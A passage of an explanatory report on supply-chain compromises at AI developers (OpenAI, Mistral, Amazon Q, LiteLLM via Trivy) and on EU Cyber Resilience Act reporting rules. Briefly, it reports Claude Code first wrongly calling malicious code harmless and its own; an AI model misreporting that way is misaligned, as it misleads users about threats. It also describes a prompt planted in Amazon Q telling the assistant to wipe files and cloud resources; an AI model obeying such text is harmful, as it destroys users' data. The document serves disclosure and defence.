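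Waiting also doesn't spare every customer from disruption. A user posted *Apple trashed CODEX this morning* on Apple's developer forum after finding Codex, OpenAI's coding app, in the trash. The user suspected a dispute between the two companies, and an Apple support engineer replied with a link to the Axios notice. The user had apparently missed both the notice and the prompts to update.

The version lists in the two notices look alike but have opposite meanings. In April, OpenAI listed the earliest versions with the new certificate, so anyone on a listed version did not need to update. In May, it listed the last versions with the old certificate, so anyone on a listed version did. Telling users to install "version X or later" would have been clearer in both notices. Comparing the lists also shows that the certificate exposed in May was the replacement OpenAI had introduced after the Axios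 compromise. Mac users who had just updated for the 8 May deadline learned five days later that they had to update again.

Businesses that allow only approved apps on their Macs may need the new certificate's fingerprint, which neither notice includes. OpenAI put it on a separate help page, where it explains that rules based on its Apple Team ID don't need to change. In the May notice, OpenAI also reported exposed keys for Windows, iOS and Android, but explained the remaining risk only for Macs.

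In its May notice, OpenAI admitted that the two infected computers didn't yet have new settings that would have prevented the download. Companies usually leave out this kind of admission. OpenAI had been rolling out the protection in phases after tracing the Axios incident in April to a workflow that fetched a moving tag instead of an exact version and didn't wait before accepting newly published packages. The malicious Axios packages were live for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine, so even a one-day waiting period would have kept them out.

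An admission like that is useful to customers because it shows that the fix was sound but the rollout was incomplete, so they can ask when OpenAI will finish it. The notice doesn't include a completion date or the reason signing certificates were in source repositories at all.

### What "no evidence" is worth

OpenAI uses the phrase "no evidence" four times in each notice. The value of that phrase depends heavily on the logs behind it.

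Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 20% chance that an intruder copied a key. If their logs would show such a copy nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the logs would show it three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 15%. With no logs, it stays at 20%. The company could truthfully write "we found no evidence" in all three cases.

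OpenAI's statements vary in the same way. It reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate and recognised them all. This is strong evidence, because a fake needs Apple's approval to open without a warning and the attacker can't easily remove Apple's record of that approval. It doesn't rule out fakes that nobody submitted to Apple. OpenAI also checked its published apps for unauthorised changes, which is a check it can complete. For user data, the notices don't describe what staff examined, so customers have only the company's word.

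Some of OpenAI's wording goes further than the evidence. OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether the incident compromised products or user data, then adds that it has found no evidence of this, which is a weaker claim. In April it also reported no evidence that its "systems" were compromised, although a malicious package had run in its signing workflow. The May notice uses the narrower and more accurate term "production systems".

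Customers who check their own build logs can mistake a missing log for a clean one. LiteLLM's March script treats a log that GitHub has already deleted like one without the bad versions, so it can finish with "No matches found". A better script would list the logs it couldn't read.

### Mistral's altered library

The worm that reached the two OpenAI computers also produced altered versions of Mistral's libraries, and this time customers could install them. Mistral (2026) published its advisory on 12 May, within about 15 hours of the malicious Python release. According to Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg*, a copy of the GitHub advisory, the release went up at about 00:05 UTC and was gone from PyPI three to four hours later.

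Mistral's advisory is probably the best of the notices here for a customer in a hurry. In it, Mistral asks customers to look for the bad versions in lock files, container images and package caches as well as on running machines, which catches copies that remain after the removal from PyPI. The steps are in a sensible order, which is to stop using the package, clean the machine, replace its secrets, then check the cloud logs. The advisory also explains that the altered npm packages pointed to a missing file and couldn't run, while version 2.4.6 of the Python library downloaded and started a second program on Linux. Customers could have looked for the advisory on Mistral's standing *Security advisories* page, where the company promises to list affected products and recommended actions each time.

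The GitHub advisory's writers had not analysed the second program, so they called its behaviour "unknown" and told Linux users to assume the worst and replace every credential within reach. This is the right way to report a gap in knowledge, because the reader still knows what to do. The advisory also reported that 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or release run in Mistral's repository, as GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records, so anyone could confirm that the release was not genuine.

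However, a developer that publishes in several places has to update all of them, and here the copies were not all kept up to date. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malware, already described the package as a credential stealer on the morning of 12 May, and Mistral's own page described it that way by 14 May. GitLab's copy of the GitHub advisory is dated 18 May, so someone who relied on that advisory could still have read that the program's behaviour was unknown.

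Mistral also became more definite about its own infrastructure. In its npm advisory, copied in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735* (2026), it wrote that there was "no indication" that the attacker had compromised that infrastructure. In the main advisory, closed after two days, it reported "no impact" on it and traced the incident to one developer's device. The investigation may well justify the change, but the advisory doesn't describe what Mistral checked.

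### Amazon's first bulletin

In July 2025 a hacker added a prompt to Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor VS Code, instructing the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* dates the insertion to 13 July. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, then shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0.

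The public learned of the Amazon Q compromise from the press. 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* on the morning of Wednesday 23 July, and AWS published its bulletin that evening, as SC Media reported. thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) preserves the first version of the bulletin, in which AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a code change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users."

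Two days later, AWS acknowledged in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension, but said a syntax error had stopped the code from working. It also gave the digest of version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove every copy, including those in derived products.

AWS has a partial defence. It had already withdrawn the bad version and released a clean one, and it reported that no customer lost data. The hacker also claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose. But the first bulletin was wrong about who had received the code, so a customer who read only that bulletin had no reason to look for it. The claim that the code didn't execute also needs qualifying. According to the public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the injected code did run when the extension started,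 but an error made its call to the assistant fail.

The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* argued that an earlier advisory would have let customers scan their computers immediately, and quoted a former AWS manager who thought the poor communication was arguably worse than the malicious code. That seems right, since customers escaped harm because the code was broken, and AWS could have told them so as soon as it had inspected the code. Neither version of the bulletin gives the date AWS learned of the problem, so it is unclear how long AWS stayed silent.

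The corrected bulletin is much better, but it gives no exposure window. It carries a new date but doesn't mention that the earlier text denied any effect on users, so someone who had read it on 23 July and closed the matter would have had to reread it to notice the correction.

### Telling paying customers first

LiteLLM's private registry has been available since 12 November 2026 and will give some customers early fixes for the worst flaws. LiteLLM promises that every fix will still become public. It says only that "organizations" will get time to upgrade, but Help Net Security described the users of an existing LiteLLM private registry as enterprise customers. LiteLLM says the same support policy otherwise covers paying and free users, so the head start is a new difference between them.

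The company has some evidence for its worry about public patches. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw LiteLLM had disclosed in April. It was the second such case in a month. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed the attacks on 8 June, at least five weeks after the disclosure, though the first attacks may have come earlier. If most victims hadn't upgraded in all that time, a private head start would have done little for them.

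The users left out are also numerous and hard to reach. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports a warning from security firm Check Point that many platforms and internal tools have LiteLLM built in, so it may be running where nobody knowingly installed it. A company that builds such a product may pay LiteLLM nothing and still have thousands of customers who depend on it. The company can't start preparing its own update until the fix is public.

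A fix is also hard to keep secret when many organisations receive it. The security firm Hudson Rock linked data stolen through LiteLLM's March compromise to 2,488 corporate domains. An attacker with a login from one registry customer could study the private fix while organisations without it remained exposed.

A short head start may still be justified for the worst flaws. It would be easier to defend if LiteLLM set the maximum length in advance, included companies that build LiteLLM into their products whether or not they pay, and published immediately at any sign of an attack. LiteLLM already fixes its own hosted service first, which needs less justification because it can do so without sending the patch to anyone.

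None of this applies to an altered release, because there is no secret to keep from the attacker. A developer can phone its largest customers, but it should publish the notice at the same time. Free users may never see the notice, since the developer usually has no address for them. They are more likely to be warned by automatic scanners that read public malware records. OSV's record for Mistral's library appeared at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, less than three hours after the package was taken down.

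## How one report uncovers a wider campaign

A developer that has warned its customers still has to find out where the intruder came from and where they went next. Tracing the attack upstream means finding how the intruder got in, which may have been through a supplier's tool, a component or someone else's stolen login. Tracing it downstream means following the stolen credentials to the systems they gave access to. Either search can lead to another company that doesn't yet know it has been compromised.

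Suppose Larkfield's staff list everything their build machine fetched in the weeks before the extra file appeared, with exact versions, and check each item against public notices. They find that the maker of a testing tool has just withdrawn a version on their list. They also list every secret the machine could read and ask each service that issued one for its usage log. In the logs, they find that someone used a storage key to open a hospital's recordings. Larkfield now has to write to the toolmaker, which can work out who else downloaded the bad version, and to the hospital, which has no other way of learning what happened. When an attacker repeats this pattern, using access gained from one victim to reach the next, the series of intrusions is called a campaign.

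### Indicators that strangers can match

The most useful thing a victim can publish is a list of indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as a file name, a digest or a network address, that show an intruder reached a system. People the victim doesn't know can search their own records for these traces.

On 8 December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that a state-backed intruder had stolen the firm's tools for testing clients' defences. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said that staff had noticed a second phone registered for one employee's two-factor login. They then traced the intrusion back to its source. On 13 December FireEye reported that the intruder had come in through Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds, whose signed updates had carried a hidden backdoor since the spring. FireEye published network addresses and detection rules with the report.

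Volexity, another security firm, recognised the intruder from them. The next day it published an account of dealing with the same group three times at an American think tank. In July 2020 it had concluded that the group had probably come in through the think tank's SolarWinds server, but it couldn't show how, so it didn't report the matter to SolarWinds. That was a normal standard of proof, but SolarWinds was best placed to check the suspicion, and the backdoor went on working at other organisations for about five more months.

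A check by one customer exposed the compromise of Codecov, which makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Many customers' pipelines downloaded Codecov's upload script afresh on every run. On 1 April 2021 the customer computed the digest of the downloaded script and found that it didn't match the one Codecov had published on GitHub. According to Codecov's notice of 15 April, an attacker had been altering the script on and off since 31 January so that it sent the secrets in customers' build systems to an outside server. The notice prompted customers to check their own systems. A week later the software company HashiCorp announced that the exposed secrets included the key it used to sign its releases, and that it had replaced the key.

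In March 2023, security firms warned that the desktop app of 3CX, which makes business phone software, was malicious. 3CX hired Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant traced the intrusion to the personal computer of an employee who had installed X_TRADER, a trading program, from the Trading Technologies website. Trading Technologies had retired the program in 2020, but in 2022 its website still offered a copy that an attacker had altered and that carried a valid signature. Mandiant published these findings on 20 April. A day later Symantec, which had searched its own records for the altered program, reported four more victims, two of them in the energy sector. If 3CX had stopped after cleaning up its own app, those companies would have had no reason to look for the altered program.

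### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua Security makes Trivy, the scanner that LiteLLM blames for its March 2026 compromise. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their pipelines. The table combines timelines from two security firms' reports, SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, with the chronology of Robert, a blogger who followed Aqua's response day by day. Times are in UTC.

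| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker takes a privileged access token from Trivy's automation on GitHub |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the theft and starts replacing credentials |
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action at malicious code |
| 19 March, 17:47 | They publish an altered scanner, Trivy 0.69.4 |
| 20 March | Aqua publishes safe versions and the first indicators |
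| 22 March | Attackers put two more altered versions on Docker Hub |
| 23 March, 12:58 | Attackers alter the GitHub action of KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx |
| 24 March, 10:39 and 10:52 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 27 March | They publish two altered versions of a library from Telnyx, a telecoms company |

The campaign could continue after 1 March because Aqua didn't cancel all the old credentials at the same time. According to its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets. In a later update, Aqua Security (2026) called its early containment "incomplete". Replacing keys one at a time may expose the new ones to an intruder who still has access, so a developer in this position has to cancel all the old ones first and accept that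 its pipeline will stop.

Researchers could link the attacks within days because the attackers, a group calling itself TeamPCP, reused an encryption key and a web address. The malware in Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM encrypted what it stole with the same RSA public key, a match that Snyk credits to researchers at Wiz. A shared key is much better evidence than a shared name, because an imitator could copy the public key from published malware but could not decrypt the stolen data without the matching private key. The LiteLLM malware also used a web address from the KICS attack, checkmarx.zone. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same connections and adds CanisterWorm, a self-spreading program on npm. SOCRadar also attributes the May attacks on TanStack and Mistral to the group.

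It was harder to establish how the altered scanner reached LiteLLM. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) says that LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest Trivy from Aqua's package store and so picked up version 0.69.4. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that every run sampled from the build logs for 19 to 24 March had installed 0.69.3, which was clean. It suggests that a developer or another automated job may have fetched the bad version from somewhere else. It also points out that a LiteLLM maintainer who publicly blamed Trivy had linked to a page built partly on Boost's own research, so the maintainer's comment was not independent confirmation. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence firm that obtained files the attackers had stolen, has since told The Hacker News (2026) that its material covers how the attackers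 got LiteLLM's publishing credential. The Trivy explanation is probably right, but the machine involved has not been publicly identified.

Aqua published indicators four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases, which gave LiteLLM enough time to cancel its publishing token. But anyone who checked the obvious build job would have found the clean scanner and wrongly cleared the pipeline. Replacing every secret the scanner might have reached was safer.

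### When the attacker controls the reporting channel

An outsider discovered the malicious LiteLLM releases because the malware had a bug. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, was using a plugin that had installed LiteLLM without his choosing it. The bug made the malware start copies of itself until his laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* logs his investigation, which he carried out with Claude Code's help. Claude Code at first told him that the suspicious code was harmless and had probably come from Claude Code itself, but by 11:40 UTC it had found the malicious file. At 11:48 a public warning went up on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and by 12:00 McMahon had written to PyPI and LiteLLM.

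Between 12:44 and 12:46, according to Snyk, 73 accounts posted 88 comments under the warning. Most were thank-you messages such as "Thanks for the tip!", which pushed the useful replies out of sight. The attackers controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and at 12:49 they used it to close the thread, 61 minutes after it had opened. A customer who found the thread then would have seen a warning that the chief executive had apparently dismissed.

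Boost Security looked up the accounts that posted the spam to hide the disclosure and found that most belonged to real developers, some with profiles going back to 2009. Their logins had presumably been stolen too. Of the 123 accounts, 89 had also appeared in a sample of the spam that buried a discussion of the Trivy attack, which gave researchers another link between the two attacks.

The suppression failed because the warning had also been posted elsewhere. FutureSearch had published its own post at 12:02, and at 13:03 it added in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the thread had been closed and that LiteLLM's maintainers were very likely compromised. Users opened a clean thread at 13:48. A developer should have at least one public channel that doesn't depend on the accounts that run its pipeline, and tell customers in advance where to find it. Anyone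 who discovers a compromise should report it to both the registry and the developer, as McMahon did.

The attackers also used Dholakia's account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Boost Security classed seven of them as customers' production deployments, and another held the means of creating licence keys. Customers whose deployments were exposed had reason to check their systems even if they had never installed either bad version, but a company would have known to warn them only by tracing what the attackers did with the stolen account.

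### Forty minutes or three hours

LiteLLM's notice gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, a figure The Hacker News and SOCRadar were still repeating in August. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25 UTC. Snyk reported about three hours. PyPI's own *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload to the quarantine.

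PyPI's figure is the one to use. FutureSearch's own log contradicts its later post, since McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious package at 11:58, half an hour after its supposed removal. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 10:39 plus 1:19 is 11:58, the minute he emailed. The download counts also rule out 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, which over 40 minutes would be

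119,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 3,000 a minute

PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. The rate over 2 hours and 32 minutes comes to about 780 a minute, which is plausible if slightly under half of all installations fetched the newest version.

The bad releases were therefore available until about 13:11. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes it believed the danger lasted, so about 60% of the downloads came later. LiteLLM's advice to suspect any installation up to 16:00 covers the whole period, but its build-log scripts stop at 12:44 by default, 27 minutes too early. A customer who trusted the 40-minute figure and checked only up to 11:19 would have missed nearly two hours.

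### What the stolen files showed

In August 2026 two security firms published analyses of files the attackers had taken. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and links 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. The linked files are mostly dumps from CI runners, the machines that carry out automated builds, and a dump can include every password and key the build had in memory. CloudSEK counted about 2,500 organisations from roughly 434,000 files. The two counts agree largely because the firms seem to have studied the same archive, so their agreement is little evidence of how complete the archive is.

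Several publications mistook CloudSEK's count of 434,000 captured files for a count of pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports "over 430,000 CI/CD pipelines", and OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports 434,000. CloudSEK partly caused the mistake, since its warning, quoted in CPO Magazine, refers to "434,000 pipeline figures". It later told The Hacker News that it had counted captured files and thefts of data, and that one file is roughly one run of one job. A pipeline that runs fifty times a day can produce fifty files or more, so the number of pipelines must be far smaller.

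Most of the exposure also predates the LiteLLM releases blamed in the headlines. SOCRadar examined the records of 2,188 organisations in the data and found that 2,085 (95%) already had files captured before 24 March, when those releases appeared. The earliest file dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the altered Trivy came out. At most 103 organisations could have been exposed through LiteLLM alone, and the rest had probably run Trivy. Hudson Rock nevertheless advised companies to look for the two LiteLLM versions and review their cloud logs from 24 March. A company that followed this advice could have found no LiteLLM, started its log review five days too late, and concluded that it was safe.

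The data also contains surprisingly few newly exposed organisations, given the 119,000 downloads of malicious LiteLLM releases. Some downloads went to scanners and mirrors, and some victims left no identifying details. But the archive may also hold only part of what the LiteLLM malware stole. A company may therefore have been exposed even if its name doesn't appear in either firm's search tool.

Finding an organisation's name doesn't prove a breach either. CloudSEK's "high confidence" label just means that it is confident whose system a file came from. The organisation is harmed only if the file also contains a secret that still works and someone uses it. The data lists 2,242 captured runs for Volkswagen but no secrets. Similarly, SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed its backdoored updates, while the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies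 that the intruders had gone on to exploit.

Some of the 2026 victims are confirmed. Checkmarx said publicly that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to reach its GitHub repositories. Mercor, an AI company that supplies training data, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM releases had affected it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy attack and took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The evidence is weaker for the property software company Guesty and the financial data company S&P Global. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* reconstructs how intruders "likely" entered both companies, and the figures for what they stole come from the ransomware gang that was trying to extort money.

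### Five months without a warning

About 140 days passed between the LiteLLM releases and the August publications. The delay did no harm to companies that read Aqua's notice in March and replaced their secrets, but it mattered to those that didn't know they had run the altered scanner, or that had replaced only some of their keys.

Many of the stolen secrets would have expired. Temporary cloud credentials typically last for hours, and the most common type SOCRadar counted was login tokens, which came from 1,001 organisations. Fixed keys don't expire, and SOCRadar found Amazon access keys from 321 organisations and private keys from 481. TechRadar reported that some of the credentials still worked in August. Within weeks of the theft, a broker was offering the data for sale on Telegram, and the attackers had announced a partnership with the Vect ransomware group. The security firm Sophos has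 confirmed at least one Vect attack that used the stolen credentials.

Evidence also expired during the delay. By default, GitHub keeps build logs for 90 days and Amazon's cloud shows 90 days of account activity. For the Trivy attack, that period ended in mid-June. The FBI issued its general warning about the campaign on 2 July, and the company lists came out in August. A company that first learned of its exposure from either could no longer use the default records to check which scanner had run or who had used its keys, so it had to assume that it had been compromised.

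No single party could have warned everyone in March, but several could have reached some of the victims:

- Aqua knew exactly which versions were bad and published that, but it couldn't see who had fetched them through GitHub.
- GitHub served the altered code and ran many of the pipelines that used it, so it was probably the best placed to list the affected projects. GitHub Actions accounted for 496 of the 1,156 organisations for which SOCRadar could identify the build system.
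- Docker could tell which logged-in accounts had downloaded the altered scanner images. It posted a general notice on 23 March, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), with its own exposure window, which began at 18:24 UTC on 19 March.
- Companies that had run the altered scanner could warn their own customers, if they knew. This mattered most for the 55 organisations whose Docker credentials SOCRadar found in the data, since an attacker could use those to publish the next altered release.

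The firms that obtained the archive could name victims. Hudson Rock doesn't say when it got the files, so it is unclear how much of the delay was avoidable. It notified more than 250 organisations over a few days in August, roughly a tenth of the domains it had identified, then gave the data to its security partners and invited everyone else to use a search tool. CloudSEK published a searchable list of names and declined to discuss with The Hacker News whether it had warned the organisations beforehand. Both firms sell this kind of intelligence, and a public list is good advertising for them. Publishing one is still better than silence, but a search tool helps only people who already suspect they should use it.

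Many victims could also have been warned directly even though nobody could name them. Hudson Rock found a large number of files with working passwords and keys but no company name, email address or server name. The service that issued a key can usually identify the account behind it, so whoever holds such an archive can send the Amazon keys to Amazon and the OpenAI keys to OpenAI. Each company can then cancel the keys or alert their owners without naming anyone publicly. This doesn't work for a password to a company's own database, but it would have worked for some of the most dangerous secrets in the archive.

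### The case for holding back

Investigators have reason to keep a finding to themselves for a while, because published indicators alert the intruder, who can then switch to new servers. This is a serious drawback when the intruder is stealthy and doesn't know anyone is looking, as at SolarWinds. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the next day, which warned the supplier but gave the intruder very little extra time.

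Keeping the indicators secret in March 2026 would have hidden them mainly from the victims. TeamPCP had boasted on its Telegram channel that another large attack was coming, and its members were manually closing disclosure threads.

Naming the wrong company is a greater danger. Hudson Rock describes a stolen file in which the programmer's email address belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the file came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. Someone relying on the email address alone would have warned the wrong security team. SOCRadar rates only 56% of its records as high confidence, so hundreds of organisations appear in the data on weaker grounds. The day after its discovery, FutureSearch mistakenly wrote that a malicious Checkmarx scanner had backdoored LiteLLM. Snyk, whose article it cited, blames Trivy. The attackers had used a web address that imitated Checkmarx's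 name, which may explain the confusion, but Checkmarx was a victim of the same campaign.

A public list of exposed companies could also help other criminals choose whom to attack while the stolen keys still work.

These are good arguments against publishing victims' names early, but much weaker arguments against publishing indicators. Publishing a list of bad versions, digests and addresses accuses nobody except the attacker, and readers can privately check their own systems against it. Investigators can privately warn the organisations they think are affected and say how sure they are. A mistaken warning does little harm in private but can drive away a company's customers if it is public. The supplier whose altered product spread the malware is an exception and should be named early, because its customers can't act without knowing which product it was. It should get a short warning first,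 as SolarWinds did.

Indicators can also be wrong or incomplete, so they need continued correction. The FBI told companies to search their GitHub accounts for repositories named tpcp-docs or docs-tpcp, which the malware created to store stolen data when it couldn't send it out. According to Aqua's advisory, the malware added extra characters after "tpcp-docs-", so a search for the exact name can miss these repositories.

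## Reporting to cybersecurity authorities

A government agency can contact some organisations that wouldn't read a published list of indicators, and it can compare reports from victims who don't know about each other. Most software developers used to decide whether to tell an agency about a compromise. That changed in the EU on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duties in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) took effect. They cover most software that companies sell there, including products already on the market. The rest of the Act, which sets security requirements for products, applies from 11 December 2027. The United States passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the government hasn't finished the rule that would bring it into force.

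### What a manufacturer must report

The Act treats a software developer as a manufacturer. Under Article 14(3), a manufacturer must report "any severe incident having an impact on the security of the product" once it becomes aware of one. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put malicious code into the product or a user's systems, or is "capable of leading to the introduction or execution of malicious code" there.

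The example of a severe incident in Recital 68 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act is an attacker who has "successfully introduced malicious code into the release channel" that the manufacturer uses for security updates. Recitals explain the articles but don't create duties, and this one mentions only security updates. But most developers ship fixes and new features through the same channel, and Article 14(5) would cover an altered release anyway.

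The words "capable of" extend the duty beyond altered releases. Hostile code that ran on a build machine could have altered the next version, even if staff removed it before anything shipped. An intruder with access to a signing key could have copied it and signed malware that customers' computers would accept. Both events look reportable under this wording, even though no customer received anything harmful. OpenAI's Axios incident was of this kind, but it happened in March 2026, before the duty began.

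*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, summarises the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 and describes a narrower duty. On this reading, the duty starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that an incident "has compromised" the product's security, which would leave out near misses. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer is safer following the Act's own wording. Even the broader reading has a limit, however. SCHUTZWERK quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, as saying that ransomware at a customer is not automatically a severe incident if it can't affect the product.

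Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. According to the BSI, a published exploit that nobody has been seen using doesn't trigger this requirement.

### Three reports through one platform

Article 14(4) requires three reports, each fuller than the last:

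- The early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware. It must cover at least whether the manufacturer suspects "unlawful or malicious acts" and, where applicable, the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
- The incident notification is due within 72 hours of the same moment. It covers the nature of the incident, a first assessment, what the manufacturer has done and what users can do.
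- The final report is due within a month of the incident notification. It adds the severity and impact, the likely root cause and the measures still under way.

The deadlines are outer limits, since the Act also requires the first two reports "without undue delay". Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to assess a suspicious signal promptly, and the clock starts only when that assessment gives reasonable certainty. A developer should therefore record both when a report arrived and when staff concluded that it was right, because the authority will probably ask about a long gap between the two. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that the Commission ties "becoming aware" to existing guidance on two other EU reporting laws, so a company can apply one test of awareness to all three.

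Manufacturers file reports through the Single Reporting Platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened on 11 September. Each report goes to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available. The CSIRTs also inform the authorities that enforce product rules.

Choosing the right CSIRT can be difficult for a developer outside the EU. A company with an EU base reports to the CSIRT of the country where it mainly makes its security decisions. A company without one goes by the location of its authorised representative or, failing that, its main importer, then its main distributor, then most of its users. An American developer that publishes straight to PyPI may have no representative, importer or distributor in the EU and only a vague idea of where its users are. ENISA's *Frequently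 Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, warns that the CSIRT may invalidate a report sent to the wrong country, and the developer would then have to file again. It therefore makes sense to identify the right CSIRT before an incident.

The platform has no programming interface, so someone has to log in and fill out the form. That person needs an EU Login account with two-factor authentication, which they can create in advance. ENISA advises companies not to register on the platform itself until they have something to report. A newly registered person can file while the CSIRT is still checking that they represent the company. A company may add up to 20 more representatives, and it should have at least two, because representatives cannot see drafts saved in each other's accounts.

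### Telling users, and when authorities may wait

Article 14(8) requires a manufacturer that has become aware of a severe incident to inform "the impacted users" and, "where appropriate", all users. Where necessary, it must also tell them how to limit the damage. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours. If the manufacturer fails to tell users in good time, the CSIRT may do so itself. Under Article 17, a CSIRT may also warn the public, or order the manufacturer to do so, after consulting the manufacturer.

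A developer that files its report with the CSIRT within 24 hours and then waits a day to tell customers has notified the wrong audience first, because the report doesn't remove malware from anyone's computer. The Act also mentions giving users the information in a machine-readable format where appropriate, which would suit package users, many of whom rely on automatic scanners.

In exceptional cases, the first CSIRT to receive a report may delay passing it to the others. The Commission adopted detailed rules on this on 11 December 2025. The European Commission's October draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), lists three grounds for delay: the information is too sensitive to share, the receiving CSIRT may be unable to keep it confidential, or an attack has compromised the reporting platform. The first ground can apply when the manufacturer expects to have a fix or user guidance within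 72 hours.

These grounds suit a vulnerability without a fix much better than an altered release. Guidance for users of an altered release is usually ready within hours, since they need only remove the version and replace the secrets. Article 16 also lets a manufacturer temporarily withhold some details from ENISA, but only when reporting an exploited vulnerability. A delay in sharing information between authorities doesn't give the manufacturer more time to report or to tell its users.

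### Which AI products the Act covers

According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), lists apps and computer programs among the examples. The Act therefore covers an AI developer's desktop apps, phone apps and editor extensions if the developer supplies them commercially in the EU. Client libraries are also downloadable, but many are free and open source, which complicates their status under the Act.

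The Cyber Resilience Act normally doesn't cover a purely hosted model. Customers who reach the model through a website or their own programs are using a service, and the Act excludes services that run entirely on the provider's side. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) makes the same distinction and identifies NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the security of important organisations, as the law that covers such services.

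The exception is what the Act calls remote data processing. A remote service counts as part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer developed the service or was responsible for its development. A developer's own chat app doesn't work without the model on the developer's servers, so the hosted model seems to be part of the product. Recital 11 gives a similar example of a phone app that depends on its maker's online service.

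Suppose an intruder alters a hosted model that one developer offers through its own app and another sells only as direct access. The first developer may have to report a severe incident, while the second may have no duty under this Act, even though customers of both receive the same altered answers. A company that builds an app on someone else's hosted model has to assess the model's risks as a dependency, but the model is not normally part of the company's own product.

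Even where the Act applies, the change has to meet one of the two tests for a severe incident. An unauthorised edit to a system prompt, like the two at xAI, introduces no malicious code in the usual sense, so it would have to affect the product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". An edit that made an assistant leak its users' files would clearly meet that test, but it is unclear whether one that steered a chatbot's answers on a political topic would.

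It is less clear whether the Act covers downloadable model weights. The Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code, and weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights packaged with the program that runs them are probably part of a product, while a bare file of weights might not be. A developer that finds tampering with weights it has published commercially should still report it, since a report takes little effort and customers are equally exposed either way.

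Two readings of the guidance also conflict over update systems. Orrick reports that build pipelines and the infrastructure for distributing security updates are internal systems, not remote data processing. SCHUTZWERK thinks a manufacturer's own update service probably counts as part of the product. The disagreement could matter for the security requirements that start in 2027, but it matters little for reporting, because the test is whether the intruder could have got malicious code into the product, wherever they broke in.

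### Components and open-source software

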